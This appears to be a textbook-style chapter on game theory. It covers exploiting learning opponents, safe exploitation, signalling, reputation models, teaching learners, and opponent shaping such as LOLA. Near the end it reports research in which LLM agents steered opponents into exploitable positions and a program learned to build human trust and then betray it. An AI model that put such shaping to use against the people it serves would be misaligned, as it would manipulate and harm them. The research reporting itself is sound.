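An opponent who knows the learning rule can also exploit it. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed in 2019 that against many standard no-regret rules, an opponent can sometimes earn more than it could by announcing any fixed strategy and letting the learner respond. The game below is close to one of theirs. The opponent, called the optimiser, chooses the row, and the learner chooses the column. The optimiser's payoff is listed first.

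| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

With a fixed strategy, the optimiser can't average more than 0. It profits only when the learner chooses Right, and the learner prefers Middle to Right unless the optimiser plays Up at least half the time. If the optimiser plays Up that often, its losses from Up against Right are at least as large as its gains from Down.

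Now suppose the learner starts with Left and then always picks the column that would have earned the most so far, as multiplicative weights does nearly all the time once one column has a clear lead. The optimiser plays Up for 100 rounds and then Down for 100. After the first 100 rounds, Left would have earned 10, Right 0 and Middle −100. Ten rounds of Down erase Left's lead over Right, and the learner moves to Right if it breaks the tie that way. It stays there for the last 90 rounds because Middle's total is still below Right's. The optimiser earns 180.

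The learner ends with a total of 0. No single column would have earned more than 0 over the 200 rounds, so the learner has no regret. But in each of the 90 rounds when it chose Right, Middle would have earned it 1. Swap regret measures how much a player could have gained by replacing one action with another wherever it used the first. The learner's swap regret is 90.

Deng and colleagues proved that against a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero, the optimiser can't do better in the long run than it could with the best fixed strategy. This is because when the learner has almost no swap regret, each column it chooses is close to a best response to the optimiser's average play over the rounds in which it chose that column. In those rounds, the optimiser therefore earns about what it would have earned by announcing that average as a fixed strategy, which in the example is at most 0.

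### Using a model that may be wrong

A player can also model its opponent but limit how much it relies on the model. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, worked out the trade-off for Matching Pennies. Suppose the player follows its model with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin. If the opponent always shows heads and the model predicts this, the player averages λ, which is 1 − λ less than it could have earned. If the model predicts tails, the player averages −λ, a shortfall of 1 + λ. They proved that no strategy can reduce one of these shortfalls without increasing the other.

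This matters only to a player who wants protection against the worst case. If the model is right with probability q, the player in this example averages λ(2q − 1). A player who cares only about the average should therefore follow the model completely if q is above one half.

In their work on safe opponent exploitation, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm looked for ways to profit from a model of an opponent without ever averaging less than the security value over a whole match. They found that in repeated zero-sum games, a player can safely go beyond equilibrium strategies only if the opponent is able to make a mistake they call a gift, which is a move that does worse than necessary against an equilibrium strategy.

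Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, meaning moves that lose on average against a player who mixes evenly, because every move averages zero against that player. If the opponent can also pass, which always loses 1, a player who mixes evenly gains 1 from each pass. It can then play one round using the move its model of the opponent favours, and even if it loses that round, it still averages at least zero over the match.

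Ordinary wins don't count, because they come from luck. Suppose a player mixes evenly in the first of two rounds and bets on its model in the second only if it won the first. An opponent who foresees the bet beats it every time. The player averages zero in the first round but wins it a third of the time, and each time it then loses 1 in the second round. Its average over the two rounds is therefore −1/3.

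Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their methods on Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game. Safe strategies that risked what they had gained from gifts earned significantly more than strategies that only chose among equilibria. Against strong opponents that changed their play, all the safe strategies did significantly better than playing a best response to the opponent model.

An opponent may also deliberately mislead the model. Suppose a player in Matching Pennies tosses a coin for ten rounds while it studies its opponent, then starts betting on what it has learned. The opponent can show heads in all ten rounds without losing anything on average, since every move averages zero against a coin. It can then switch to tails and win until the player notices. If the player had bet on heads from the second round, the opponent would have lost nine rounds to create the same false impression. A cautious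 learning period therefore protects the player while it lasts, but also lets the opponent set up a deception without losing on average.

### When modelling is worth almost nothing

A player with a dominant strategy gains nothing from predicting what others will do, and neither does a player in a zero-sum game whose opponent is playing its equilibrium strategy.

Even when an opponent has a habit, a simple learning rule may capture most of the gain from exploiting it. Suppose an opponent in Matching Pennies shows heads 60% of the time, independently in each round. A matcher who knew this would always show heads and average 0.2 a round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds. Payoffs here range from −1 to 1, so the limit on regret doubles to about 37. A matcher using multiplicative weights can therefore expect at least 163, and a perfect model would add at most 37. If building the model took effort worth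 more than that, the matcher would do better without it.

A player whose only alternative is tossing a coin has more to gain from modelling its opponent. If the model gains the player 0.2 a round and takes effort worth 5, the player must use it for 25 rounds to recover that effort. If the match ends or the opponent changes its habits before then, the player would have done better to keep tossing the coin.

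## Signalling and reputation

An agent that would gain little from predicting others may still gain from managing its image, meaning what they believe about it. Suppose a new restaurant wants customers to expect careful cooking. It could signal this by renting an expensive site that only a restaurant with returning customers can afford. Signalling means taking an action that is harder for some types of agent than for others. The restaurant could also build a reputation, a record from which others infer its type, by cooking carefully every night and letting word spread. Or it could make a commitment, such as a binding promise to pay a large penalty for every careless meal. This fixes its future conduct, so customers need not infer its type.

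### Paying to look different

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies employers who can't tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them. Employers can use a signal such as education to tell productive applicants from the rest only if it is easier for the productive ones to get. If it is equally hard for everyone to get, any wage that persuades one group to get the education also persuades the other.

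In Spence's example, some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and doesn't make anyone more productive. Suppose an employer believes that applicants with at least y units of education produce 2 and the rest produce 1, and pays them those amounts. The less productive applicants won't get the education if 2 − y is below 1, which means y is above 1. The more productive applicants will get it if 2 − y/2 is above 1, which means y is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms its beliefs.

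With a threshold of 1.2, productive applicants end up with 1.4 and the others with 1. If the groups are the same size and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5, so both groups would prefer no signalling. But a productive applicant who skips education while other productive applicants get it receives only 1. If productive applicants make up only a fifth of the total, signalling helps them, because the average wage without it is 1.2. A threshold of 1.9 would sort applicants equally well but leave the productive ones with only 1.05.

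Everyone can also end up paying for a signal that carries no information. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is in the less productive group. It pays them 1 and everyone else 1.5. After paying for the education, less productive applicants get 1.1 and productive ones get 1.3, so they all buy it, and the employer never meets an applicant who could prove its assumption wrong. All the applicants would be better off if the employer dropped the requirement and paid everyone 1.5.

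Signalling can take very little thought. Spence points out that job applicants needn't think of themselves as signalling, because they only have to compare the wages on offer with the cost of education. Most also look for work too rarely to build much of a reputation, whereas a firm that faces the same situation many times can rely on its record.

### The chain-store paradox

Suppose a chain has shops in 100 towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 2 in that town and the rival earns 0. If the rival enters and the chain shares the market, the chain earns 0 and the rival earns 0.5. If the chain fights a price war instead, the chain earns −1 and the rival earns −0.5. Fighting the first few rivals seems like a sensible way to deter the rest.

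Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that standard theory predicts every rival will enter and the chain will never fight. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it shares. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier town, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. Even if the chain had fought 50 rivals in a row, the 51st should still expect it to share.

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) changed one assumption. The rivals now think there is a small chance, say 10%, that the chain is a tough type that prefers fighting to sharing. With the payoffs above, a rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 50%. If the chain then fights, the rivals' estimate of the probability that it is tough at least doubles. Starting from 10%, that estimate can double at most three times without passing 100%.

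In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the first 97 rivals stay out, so an ordinary chain, one that would rather share than fight, earns 2 in each of these towns without fighting. If a rival entered early, the chain would fight, because sharing would reveal its type and bring in every later rival.

The 98th rival enters, and an ordinary chain fights it with probability 1/3. The overall chance of a fight is therefore 40%, and a fight raises the probability that the chain is tough to 25%. The 99th rival is then indifferent and stays out half the time. Fighting lowers an ordinary chain's payoff by 1 but gives it an even chance of earning 2 in the next town, so it is willing to randomise. If the initial chance of toughness were one in a thousand, only the last nine rivals would ever enter.

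Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern in a model where rivals suspect the chain store might follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting. The chain fights early and becomes willing to share the market near the end. As rivals' suspicion shrinks towards zero, price wars almost disappear, but the threat still deters rivals.

Kreps and Wilson also report Paul Milgrom's observation that the chain still has a reason to fight even if every rival knows it is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The first rival can foresee this and stay out.

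### Why distrust runs out

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), Levine and Fudenberg proved a more general result without working out what every type does in equilibrium. In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. The long-lived player's Stackelberg strategy is the fixed action it would most like to commit to, and its Stackelberg payoff is what it would earn from that commitment.

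In the restaurant's case, suppose each customer orders a full meal if they think careful cooking is at least as likely as not, and a snack otherwise. The restaurant's payoffs are:

| | Customer orders a meal | Customer orders a snack |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful cooking** | 2 | 0 |
| **Careless cooking** | 3 | 1 |

Careless cooking always earns the restaurant 1 more that night than careful cooking. If the restaurant served only one customer, it would cook carelessly, the customer would order a snack, and the restaurant would earn 1. If it could commit to careful cooking, it would earn 2, its Stackelberg payoff.

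Now suppose customers initially think there is a 1% chance that the restaurant is a committed type that always cooks carefully. Let μ be their current probability that it is this type, and p their overall probability that tonight's cooking will be careful. After a careful night, Bayes' rule changes μ to μ/p, because the committed type was certain to cook carefully. A customer orders a snack only if p is below 1/2, so μ more than doubles after each careful night on which the customer orders a snack. After six such nights, μ is above 64%. A seventh would take it above 128%, which is impossible, so if the restaurant always cooks carefully, customers order snacks on at most six nights.

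*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general formula. If observers start with probability μ₀ on the committed type and distrust the player only when p is below q, they can distrust the player at most log μ₀ / log q times. For the restaurant, this limit is 6.6, which means at most six nights. Making the starting probability 10,000 times smaller, at one in a million, would raise the limit only to 19 nights.

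An ordinary restaurant can get the same limit by imitating the committed type. It doesn't have to convince customers that it is committed, because if they expect even ordinary restaurants to cook carefully, they order full meals even though μ hardly changes.

### Who should invest in an image, and when

The limit on distrust doesn't depend on how long the restaurant stays open, so careful cooking earns at least 2(N − 6) over N nights. Careless cooking earns at least N, so careful cooking has the larger guarantee if the restaurant expects to serve more than 12 nights. If each night counts δ times as much as the night before, careful cooking guarantees an average of at least 2δ⁶, which is 1.88 when δ is 0.99, 1.06 when it is 0.9 and 0.52 when it is 0.8. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that a player must expect to keep playing for a very long time to be sure of nearly the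 full Stackelberg payoff.

An impatient chain may also have no reason to fight. A fight costs it 1 now and can bring in at most 2 in each later town. If the chain values profit in each town less than a third as much as profit in the one before, the later gains add up to less than 1, and an ordinary chain shares as soon as a rival enters.

Good conduct changes beliefs most when people don't expect it. A careful meal more than doubles μ, the probability the customer assigns to the restaurant being the committed type, if the customer expected carelessness, but raises it by only about 5% if the customer was 95% sure of careful cooking. The restaurant therefore does most of the work of building its image early and benefits later. However, the six nights of distrust don't have to be the first six, and the restaurant can't relax once it has won people over. If customers can see exactly how it cooks,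 one careless night proves that it isn't the committed type.

In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who wanted to teach its partner had to estimate how many rounds the partner would take to learn. Levine and Fudenberg's result replaces that estimate with an upper limit, which the restaurant can reach by following a simple rule. The restaurant does not need to model how any particular customer thinks, as long as customers see the record, update by Bayes' rule and give the committed type some probability from the start.

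Reputations can still wear out if observers see conduct imperfectly. Suppose customers rely on reviews and even careful restaurants get a bad one now and then. A restaurant with an excellent reputation can cut corners occasionally, because one more bad review barely changes what people think. But these lapses add up, and customers eventually work out that the restaurant is ordinary. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved a general version of this. Mailath and Samuelson's 2015 survey, *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describes the lower limit on the player's payoff as valid at the outset but irrelevant in the long run when observation is imperfect.

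Wolitzky describes two ways reputation can last. If restaurants occasionally change hands, customers never become certain of a restaurant's type, so good conduct keeps its value. If customers see only the recent record, the restaurant may repeat a cycle of behaving well until its visible record is clean and then exploiting the trust this earns.

### When the right action looks bad

Careful cooking helps both a restaurant's image and its customers. But Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, show that concern for one's image can destroy all the gains from trade. Their example is a car mechanic whose customers can't tell what their cars need.

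Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability. Later customers see which repair the mechanic did, but not whether it was the right one. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to both the customer and an honest mechanic, and the wrong one is worth −2 to both. If the customer stays away, both get 0. Their interests are therefore the same, and if customers are certain that the mechanic is honest, there is an equilibrium in which every car gets the right repair.

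Now suppose customers think there is a 10% chance that the mechanic is a bad type, who replaces every engine. An honest mechanic replaces half of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Successive replacements raise the probability from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. A visit to the bad type is worth −0.5 on average, so customers stay away once the probability passes two thirds, which takes five replacements in a row. A single tune-up proves that the mechanic isn't the bad type.

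Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced four engines in a row, and the fifth car also needs a new engine. Replacing it earns 1 but drives away all future customers. Doing a tune-up loses 2, but if customers trust the mechanic from then on, each later visit is worth 1. If each visit counts δ times as much as the one before, the tune-up is better for the mechanic when −2 + δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 1, or when δ is above 0.75. A patient mechanic would therefore give the fifth car a tune-up whatever it needed.

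The fifth customer foresees this, expects −0.5 from either type of mechanic, and stays away. Four replacements are then enough to lose all future business, so the mechanic has the same reason to avoid a fourth replacement, and the fourth customer stays away as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so the mechanic never gets any work.

If customers couldn't see the record, they would all come, because each visit would be worth 0.85 to them on average. They would also come at first if the mechanic's δ were below 0.75, because an impatient mechanic would always do the right repair. Patience makes the mechanic untrustworthy here, although it makes a good reputation more valuable to the restaurant.

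### What separates the restaurant from the mechanic

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, extended the example to a wider class of games, including advice from doctors and stockbrokers. The collapse depends on several conditions, and most of them don't hold for the restaurant:

- Observers can stay away, and if they do, they learn nothing new. A doubtful diner still orders a snack and sees how the restaurant cooks.
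- Every action that would attract observers can look like the work of a bad type. Careful cooking never looks careless, but an honest mechanic has to replace engines.
- The agent can avoid looking bad by doing something worse, such as an unnecessary tune-up.
- Nothing observers can do hurts the agent more than staying away.
- Types committed to good conduct are too rare to bring observers in by themselves.

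Changing one of these conditions can rescue the market. In one of Ely and colleagues' examples, the long-lived player can also publicly do something that attracts customers, such as giving away money. An honest mechanic does this once and has customers from then on. This action works like one of Spence's signals, except that the bad type avoids it out of fixed habit, not because it is too expensive.

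Committed honest mechanics help if there are enough of them. With the payoffs above, customers who see at least a one in three chance of meeting one will come even if they expect every other mechanic to give all cars the same repair. An ordinary mechanic can then do one tune-up regardless of what the car needs, which proves they aren't the bad type, and repair honestly afterwards. Outnumbering bad mechanics isn't enough, because if both types are very rare, a run of engine replacements makes the bad type likely while the committed honest type is still too unlikely to attract customers.

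The collapse also depends on customers who think only about their own visit. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when everyone has long-run objectives. But far-sighted observers can make an ordinary reputation harder to build. Wolitzky explains that a regular customer may suspect the restaurant of cooking carefully only until the customer starts to trust it. The restaurant cannot disprove this however many snacks it cooks carefully, so Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee no longer holds in general.

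In the Battle of the Sexes, two equally patient players may both want a reputation for never giving way. Each would earn 2 a round if the other believed it, but they can't both succeed. Kreps and Wilson found that when the chain store and a single rival it faces repeatedly might each be tough, they fight a price war in which each holds out for the other to give in. If the players could instead bind themselves in advance, they might race to do so first.

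### Where committed types come from

The main objection to these models is that they assume committed types without explaining them. Kreps and Wilson defend the assumption on the grounds that real rivals can never be certain of a firm's costs or of whether its managers enjoy a fight. This makes it reasonable to include some unusual types, but it doesn't determine which ones. For example, a small chance that the chain always shares would leave Selten's result unchanged. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that, in a long enough game, a theorist can support almost any payoffs that are better for everyone than those of a one-round equilibrium by choosing a suitable unusual type.

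Levine and Fudenberg's result is less sensitive to the choice of types. The limit of six nights holds as long as customers give a 1% chance to the type that always cooks carefully, however many other types they believe in. But the mechanic's case shows that the choice can still matter a great deal when observers can stay away. Ely and colleagues have some sympathy for the view that bad types are more plausible than types committed to good conduct, but they prefer models that allow for many types, especially types that follow simple rules. Other theorists have tried to do without committed types, as in *Trust and Betrayals*.

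Whether an agent should invest in its image depends on what its observers already believe. If customers think there is a 1% chance that the restaurant is committed to cooking carefully, it needs more than 12 nights for careful cooking to guarantee a better payoff than careless cooking. If they think the chance is one in a million, it needs more than 38. If they rule out the possibility, there is no guarantee, because doubling a probability of zero still gives zero. The restaurant doesn't need to model each customer's reasoning, but it does need to estimate their initial beliefs.

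## Teaching an opponent that is learning

Reputation works on observers who already think the agent might be a committed type, as the restaurant's customers did. Teaching can work on a learner who lacks this belief and only expects the future to resemble the past. Its success therefore depends on the rule the learner uses to predict the next move from past ones and choose an action.

One common model of such a rule gives the latest move a weight of 1, the move before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. A learner with γ = 0 expects the last move again. With γ = 1, all moves count equally, which is fictitious play. Suppose a partner who has always chosen B switches to A for good. After k rounds of A, the learner thinks the next move will be A with probability 1 − γ^k. If the learner also switches to A once that probability passes two thirds, as in the Battle of the Sexes, the partner must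 play A for two rounds when γ is 0.5 and 11 when γ is 0.9 before the learner switches.

A teacher needs to estimate how quickly the learner updates, how it will act on its new prediction, and how many rounds will be left to benefit from the change. Until the learner follows, the teacher gives up the difference in payoff between its best response to the learner's current play and the move it is teaching the learner to expect.

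In *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) modelled a population of adaptive learners and sophisticated players. The sophisticated players forecast the learners' moves from their learning rule, and the far-sighted ones choose the series of moves with the highest total payoff over several rounds. In repeated lending games, where a borrower may repay early loans to keep getting new ones, this model predicted people's choices better than a version of the type-based theory of reputation.

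### Who teaches, and for how long

A move that looks like teaching may be a best response to an odd prediction. To tell the two apart, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*, asked 64 New York University students to predict their partner's move each round and paid them for accuracy. Pairs played a game with three actions each for 20 rounds, then everyone changed partners and played another game. Each game had one equilibrium without randomisation, and no other outcome was better for both players, so it was fairly obvious what to teach.

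Of the 64 pairs, 33 settled on the equilibrium. When students departed from their best response in the first ten rounds, they chose the equilibrium action 62% of the time in one game and 46% in the other, whereas random errors would have produced 33%. In pairs that settled, the first player to do so began playing the equilibrium action three to four rounds before their own predictions justified it. The second player's actions and predictions changed almost together. Hyndman and colleagues call the first player a teacher and the second a follower, but they acknowledge that sorting players by who moved first could by itself create some of this difference.

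Many of the pairs that never settled had teachers too. In these pairs, 20 players chose the equilibrium action at least three times in a row, usually even though their own predictions at the start favoured another action. These attempts lasted 5.6 rounds on average, longer than the 3.2 rounds the other player took on average to catch up in successful pairs where one player led. The attempts failed because the partners learned slowly, rather than because the teachers lacked patience. The average estimate of γ was 0.56 for followers in one game and 0.62 in the other, but 0.85 for players in pairs that never settled. In the example with A and B, a learner with a γ of 0.56 needs two rounds of teaching and one with 0.85 needs seven.

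Slow learning can also reduce the learner's own earnings. One student taught their partner for ten rounds before giving up. The partner tried the equilibrium action in the fourth round and would have earned 37% more by sticking with it.

Teaching should be harder when partners change every round or when players can't see each other's payoffs. With either change, equilibrium play in the first ten rounds fell from 57% to about 29% in one game and from 46% to below 20% in the other. Learning rules based only on past rounds predict no such fall. Players can also reach equilibrium without teaching, but it may take much longer. In the last ten of 60 rounds, players with changing partners chose the equilibrium action 93% of the time in the game they could solve by ruling out bad actions one after another, but only 6% of the time in the other game.

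People also teach more when they gain more from it and lose less while doing it. *Learning and Sophistication* (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) used games with two equilibria, one better for both players, and varied how much one player would gain if teaching succeeded and lose while teaching. When the gain was large and the loss small, 53% of pairs settled on the better equilibrium, compared with 27% when the gain was small and the loss large.

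### When both players teach

Partners who want different outcomes may both try to teach. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, had pairs play this game for 30 rounds, again with paid predictions:

| | Column chooses X | Column chooses Y | Column chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses X** | 40, 52 | 22, 46 | 40, 52 |
| **Row chooses Y** | 35, 40 | 10, 20 | 44, 46 |
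| **Row chooses Z** | 40, 52 | 30, 60 | 40, 52 |

Each player's favourite equilibrium is the one where they choose Y and the other chooses Z. They can compromise by both choosing X, but they do very badly if both choose Y. Suppose the column player holds out with Y for k rounds and then gives in. A row player who always chooses Y earns 10k + 44(30 − k) over 30 rounds, compared with 900 for giving way from the start, so insisting pays off if k is at most 12. The limit for a column player in the same position is 10, so either player can justify holding out for many rounds if they expect the other to give in.

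Of the 17 pairs with usable data and a fixed partner, six ended up at the row player's favourite outcome, six at the column player's, two at the compromise and three at no consistent outcome. Hyndman and colleagues applied their stricter test, which allows no later departures, to the same data. Only three pairs had settled after 20 rounds and nine after 30, and none of the nine chose the compromise.

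Persistence seems to have helped column players. Those who got their favourite outcome had chosen Y against their own predictions in 26% of rounds, compared with 12% for those whose partners got theirs, though each group had only six pairs. Column players also chose Y against their predictions more often with a fixed partner than with changing partners (6.6 times compared with 4.0), while row players showed no such increase in teaching. Terracol and Vaksmann attribute this difference to the column player's larger gain from getting their favourite instead of the compromise, which is 8 compared with the row player's 4. But both players gain 14 from getting their favourite instead of giving way, and column players didn't get their favourite in more pairs than row players did, despite teaching more.

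### People against learning algorithms

When the learner is human, researchers have to estimate the learning rule. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) instead used computer learners whose rules the researchers had chosen. More than 600 people, most of them online, played 40 rounds against a computer that followed one of five learning rules, with some noise added. They knew they were playing against a program but not which one.

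The player and the computer ran competing firms, and each chose how much to produce. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes s earns (108 − q − s)q, as long as the price stays above zero. In equilibrium, both make 36 units and earn 1,296. If one firm always makes 54, the other's best response is to make 27, and the first firm then earns 1,458 while the second earns 729.

One of the programs played the best response to the player's last quantity, (108 − q)/2. Online players produced 52 on average against it, close to the ideal fixed quantity of 54. One player found something better, a repeating cycle of four quantities. Without the noise, it works like this:

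| Player makes | Computer makes | Player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The player floods the market, which loses 108 but drives the computer out for the next round, and then profits while the computer recovers. This cycle averages 1,520, and the best possible cycle averages 1,522.

Some people seem to have studied the program before trying to lead it. Against the best-response program, 25% of first-time players varied their quantities much more in the first ten rounds than later. Among repeat players, that share fell to 17%, while the share who produced at least 50 in nearly every round rose from 19% to 32%. Online players chose whether to play again, so some of the change may be due to which players came back.

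Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player that knew the computer's next move and played the best response to it, but ignored how this would affect later moves. Repeat players did better than this simulated player against three of the five programs. Against these three, influencing the opponent was therefore worth more than predicting its next move perfectly, although luck contributed a lot to the result against one of them, a program that repeated moves that had earned high payoffs.

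A program that copied the more profitable firm was much harder to teach. Both firms sell at the same price, so the one that produces more earns more whenever the price is above cost. A player who increases output to make this program cut back teaches it to increase output too, and if both firms reach an output of 54, their profits fall to zero. First-time players earned less than half as much against this program as against the best-response program, and the copying program earned more than they did.

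People were much less aggressive against other people in a similar experiment, so these results may overstate how often they teach each other.

### Opponent shaping

Machine-learning researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent chooses its actions for their effect on how another agent learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with a method called LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that determine two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁, treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the opponent's next learning step. It assumes the opponent is an ordinary learner, so Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the opponent's learning rate. With one parameter each and a learning rate of δ, the LOLA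 agent's own step is

Δθ₁ = δ [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)(∂V₁/∂θ₂)].

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second is the effect of θ₁ on the direction of the opponent's learning, multiplied by how much the agent gains when the opponent moves in that direction.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 8. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability c in each round. The LOLA agent cooperates with probability r if the learner cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Over a long game, their average payoffs are V₁ = −3 + 8c − 2rc for the LOLA agent and V₂ = −3 + 8rc − 2c for the learner.

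Suppose c starts at 0.5 and r at 0.2. The learner's gradient is 8r − 2 = −0.4, so it moves towards defection. The LOLA agent's ordinary gradient is −2c = −1, which on its own would make it less generous. But the shaping term, η × 8 × (8 − 2r), is 6.08 if η is 0.1, which outweighs this, so the LOLA agent raises r. Once r passes 1/4, the learner's gradient turns positive and the learner starts to cooperate more.

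Ordinary learners usually end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes how two LOLA agents instead learned a strategy close to tit for tat. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as one of the first general learning methods to discover this strategy.

### What LOLA gets wrong

LOLA needs an accurate model of how the opponent learns. If η in the example is actually 0.01, the shaping term is only 0.61 and no longer outweighs the ordinary gradient of −1. A LOLA agent using η = 0.1 would keep giving up reward to teach an opponent that learns too slowly, much like the failed teachers in New York.

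It also needs second derivatives, and either the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them from past moves. If each agent has a million parameters, the cross-derivative has 10^12 entries. A program can avoid writing them all out, but it still has to differentiate through the opponent's learning step, often using noisy estimates.

Another problem arises when both agents use LOLA, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. Suppose two herders share a pasture. If one has x hundred animals and the other has y hundred, the first earns 2x − (x + y)². Two ordinary learners settle at a total of 100 animals. A LOLA herder keeps more, expecting the neighbour to cut back. If both use LOLA with η = 0.1, the total settles at 125. With equal herds, each then earns −0.31 instead of 0. *COLA* calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without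 adapting itself.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores a term that LOLA leaves out, which adjusts the agent's own step to the opponent's expected move. It also limits shaping so that learning still converges. *COLA* looks for a pair of learning rules that predict each other correctly. *LOQA* (2024) avoids modelling the opponent's learning step by assuming that opponents favour actions in proportion to how valuable they seem.

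Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues presented in 2025, needs no second derivatives either. It reinforces actions that also benefit the opponent when the game has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the opponent when it has gone badly. The agent still has to see the opponent's rewards to judge how an action affects the opponent.

Language-model agents can shape how opponents learn without access to their parameters. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the shaper plays a series of episodes, and the opponent learns between them. The shaper gets a running text summary of both sides' moves and learns from the results of the whole series, so it can learn to accept a worse result in one episode for a better one later. Shapers steered opponents into exploitable positions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies and Chicken, and improved coordination in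 games where the players had more interests in common.

### Manipulation or a route to cooperation

The Prisoner's Dilemma example can end in exploitation or cooperation, depending on r. If the LOLA agent sets r at 0.3, the learner still gains by cooperating more, and eventually cooperates every time. The learner then averages −2.6, barely better than the −3 from mutual defection, while the LOLA agent averages 4.4. Researchers call this extortion. If r is 1, both agents end up cooperating and average 3.

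*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser, 2026) found that the threat of extortion can lead agents to cooperate. They trained sequence models against a wide variety of opponents. The models learned to work out whom they were facing and adapt within a single episode, without changing their parameters. This made them open to extortion, because another agent could learn to steer their adaptation. When both agents could do this, the pressure they put on each other led them to cooperate.

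The example suggests why. If both players cooperate only 30% of the time after the other cooperates, and never after the other defects, they soon stop cooperating and both average about −3. An extortionate strategy works only against someone who gives in to it, so two extortionists both do better by becoming more generous.

Agents don't always benefit from being able to shape each other, though. The two LOLA herders did worse than ordinary learners, and some of Terracol and Vaksmann's pairs fought for most of the game. Learners don't always gain from being taught, either. The extorted learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma still gets 0.4 more than it would from mutual defection, but a firm whose rival teaches it to make 27 units earns 729 instead of 1,296.

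Teachers may also cooperate only while it benefits them. Dietmar Fehr, Dorothea Kübler and David Danz ran an experiment with a game whose only equilibrium was worse for both players than another outcome. Six of 27 pairs reached the better outcome and kept to it until the last round. In all six, the player with more to gain from teaching that outcome then switched to a more profitable move.

The outcome depends on the teacher's goal as well as its method. In 2020 Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan used simulated players fitted to human behaviour to train programs that steer people in a game of trust. A program rewarded for its own earnings learned to build trust and then betray it, while one rewarded for fairness led people to more equal outcomes.

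## When observation is costly and deliberation is visible

Teaching and reputation both depend on being observed. The restaurant benefited from cooking carefully because customers saw its record, and students could teach their partners because the partners saw every move. But watching takes effort, and observers' effort is limited too. If they decide not to look, the agent's work on its image has no effect.

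### A slightly blurred view

On a single evening, the restaurant decides how to cook, then the customer looks into the kitchen and orders. As before, careful cooking earns the restaurant 2 from a full meal and 0 from a snack, while careless cooking earns 3 from a full meal and 1 from a snack. If the customer can see clearly into the kitchen, the restaurant cooks carefully, because a customer who saw careless cooking would order only a snack.

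Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens when observation is slightly unreliable. Suppose the customer misreads the kitchen 1% of the time. A customer who is certain that the restaurant cooks carefully will treat any sign of carelessness as a misreading and order a meal anyway. But then the restaurant does better by cooking carelessly, which earns it 3. The only equilibrium without randomisation is therefore careless cooking and a snack, just as if the customer couldn't see the kitchen at all. The same argument holds if the customer misreads the kitchen only one evening in a million.

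Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Suppose the restaurant cooks carefully 99% of the time. Its occasional lapses give the customer a reason to believe signs of carelessness. When the customer sees such signs, a real lapse and a misreading are equally likely, so they are willing to order either a meal or a snack. If they order a meal 49% of the time after a bad sign, and always after a good one, the restaurant averages 1.99 however it cooks. It is therefore willing to randomise, and it earns almost as much as it would if the customer could see the cooking clearly.

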